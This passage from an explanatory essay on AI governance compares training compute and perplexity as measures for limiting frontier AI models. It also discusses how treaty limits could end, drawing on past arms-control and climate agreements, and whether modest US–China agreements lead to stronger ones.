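His fourth institution also fits badly with an agreement between the United States and China. An allied project would reduce the number of developers in the democracies, but Beijing would see its rivals pooling chips and talent to win. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase, when the allies would be strongest, and by then China might have little faith in their restraint.

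### What a limit would be measured in

Belfield and the draft treaty both count training compute. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes it as a shared metric for the whole industry.

To compute it, a tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. Over *N* fragments, the loss and the perplexity are

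$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments of text. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum allowed loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for model loss on private code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the plan from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, companies would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone.

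A limit on loss is attractive because loss reflects better methods as well as more chips. A company that halved the computing power needed for a given model could then train a more capable one under a limit on operations, but not under a limit on loss.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that nobody can compare it with OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model might score 0.80 on one company's files and 0.75 on another's. That difference is more than a fifth of the distance from GPT-3.5 to the models that solve open problems. A shared test would remove this difficulty, though companies would have to keep it out of their training data.

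Kaplan's second objection is harder to resolve. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning rewards it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. If companies could not improve the first stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

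| | Training compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| How inspectors could check it | By counting chips and examining records of their use | By running the model on a secret test |
| Better methods in the first stage of training | Escape the limit | Count toward the limit |
| Later reinforcement learning | Counts, if the rule covers all training | Escapes the limit |
| An easy way to cheat | Train on undeclared chips | Submit a weaker model for testing |

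Compute is the better measure for a treaty between rivals, since inspectors can learn something about it without access to the model. Perplexity might help among companies that already admit evaluators. A rule could also use both, so that a developer who exploited the gap in one measure would still be constrained by the other.

OpenAI has not solved the trust problem. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluating its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply includes evaluators inside the companies.

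### How a limit would end

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit terms of past treaties and found that none defines when its purpose has been achieved. The treaties either set a fixed term or describe how an unhappy member may leave. The table lists five of these treaties, with a few dates added.

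| Treaty | Term | How a member could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Two years' notice, with no reason required | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made permanent | By citing "extraordinary events" | North Korea left in 2003, though many members don't recognize its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | By citing "extraordinary events" | The United States left in 2002 |
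| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus 5 at most | By citing "extraordinary events" | Expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left twice |

Finke considers several tests of when it would be safe to relax a limit on AI training compute. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced enough, but governments might disagree with it about which dangers matter. A long period without AI accidents would be easier to observe, but it would provide little evidence about the safety of stronger models, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident.

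Finke recommends postponing the choice. Governments would accept the limit for five years and set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing it. If they could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, because the notice must be short enough for members to stay ahead of an outsider who suddenly acquires enough chips to reach the limit.

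Extending a temporary limit needs everyone's consent, so the government most eager to resume could end it by refusing, even if AI were still dangerous. Companies that expected this would prepare to train larger models on the day the limit expired. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the limit until certain results are achieved, including a consensus that alignment methods work. They accept that this could take decades, but a government that came to doubt it would ever happen would have a strong reason to withdraw. Choosing between the two designs therefore means weighing the risk that the limit ends too soon against the risk that members abandon it.

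### Stepping stones or substitutes

Supporters of modest agreements think these agreements make stronger ones possible. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Belfield's phases and the staged version of the draft treaty rest on a similar hope.

The best evidence comes from agreements on Europe's armies. In 1975, 35 countries promised to give three weeks' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections that no government could refuse. In 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to cut their tanks and artillery. Officers who had spent years exchanging notices and visiting exercises knew how to check the cuts. But the notices might not have led to cuts without Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the intervening years.

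The 1963 test ban supports the opposite view, that a partial agreement can reduce pressure for a complete one. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and pressure for a complete ban faded. Governments took another 33 years to agree on one. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association had a similar worry about the Shenzhen summit. AP quotes him as wanting more than "diplomatic theater".

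An agreement seems most likely to take the place of a stronger one when it removes the visible harm without slowing the underlying race. An incident channel carries little of that risk, since each alert would remind both governments of the danger. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions carries more, because leaders can cite it as proof that they have dealt with military AI. The companies' White House accord could likewise take the place of stronger domestic rules.

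A more serious objection to starting small is that it is slow. Fifteen years passed between the first notices of military exercises and cuts in tanks. Even the ozone negotiators, who moved unusually fast, needed two years to get from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which required no cuts, to the Montreal Protocol. Finke would therefore reverse their order for AI, imposing the limit before anyone had settled the conditions for lifting it. That would protect people sooner, but governments would have to accept the more burdensome part first, which neither Trump nor Xi has offered to do.

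An agreement to give advance notice of training runs, the rule Daley considers, may be the most useful one within reach. The two governments would have to define a training run, choose a threshold and decide what evidence to exchange, all of which they would also need to do for a later limit on training runs.
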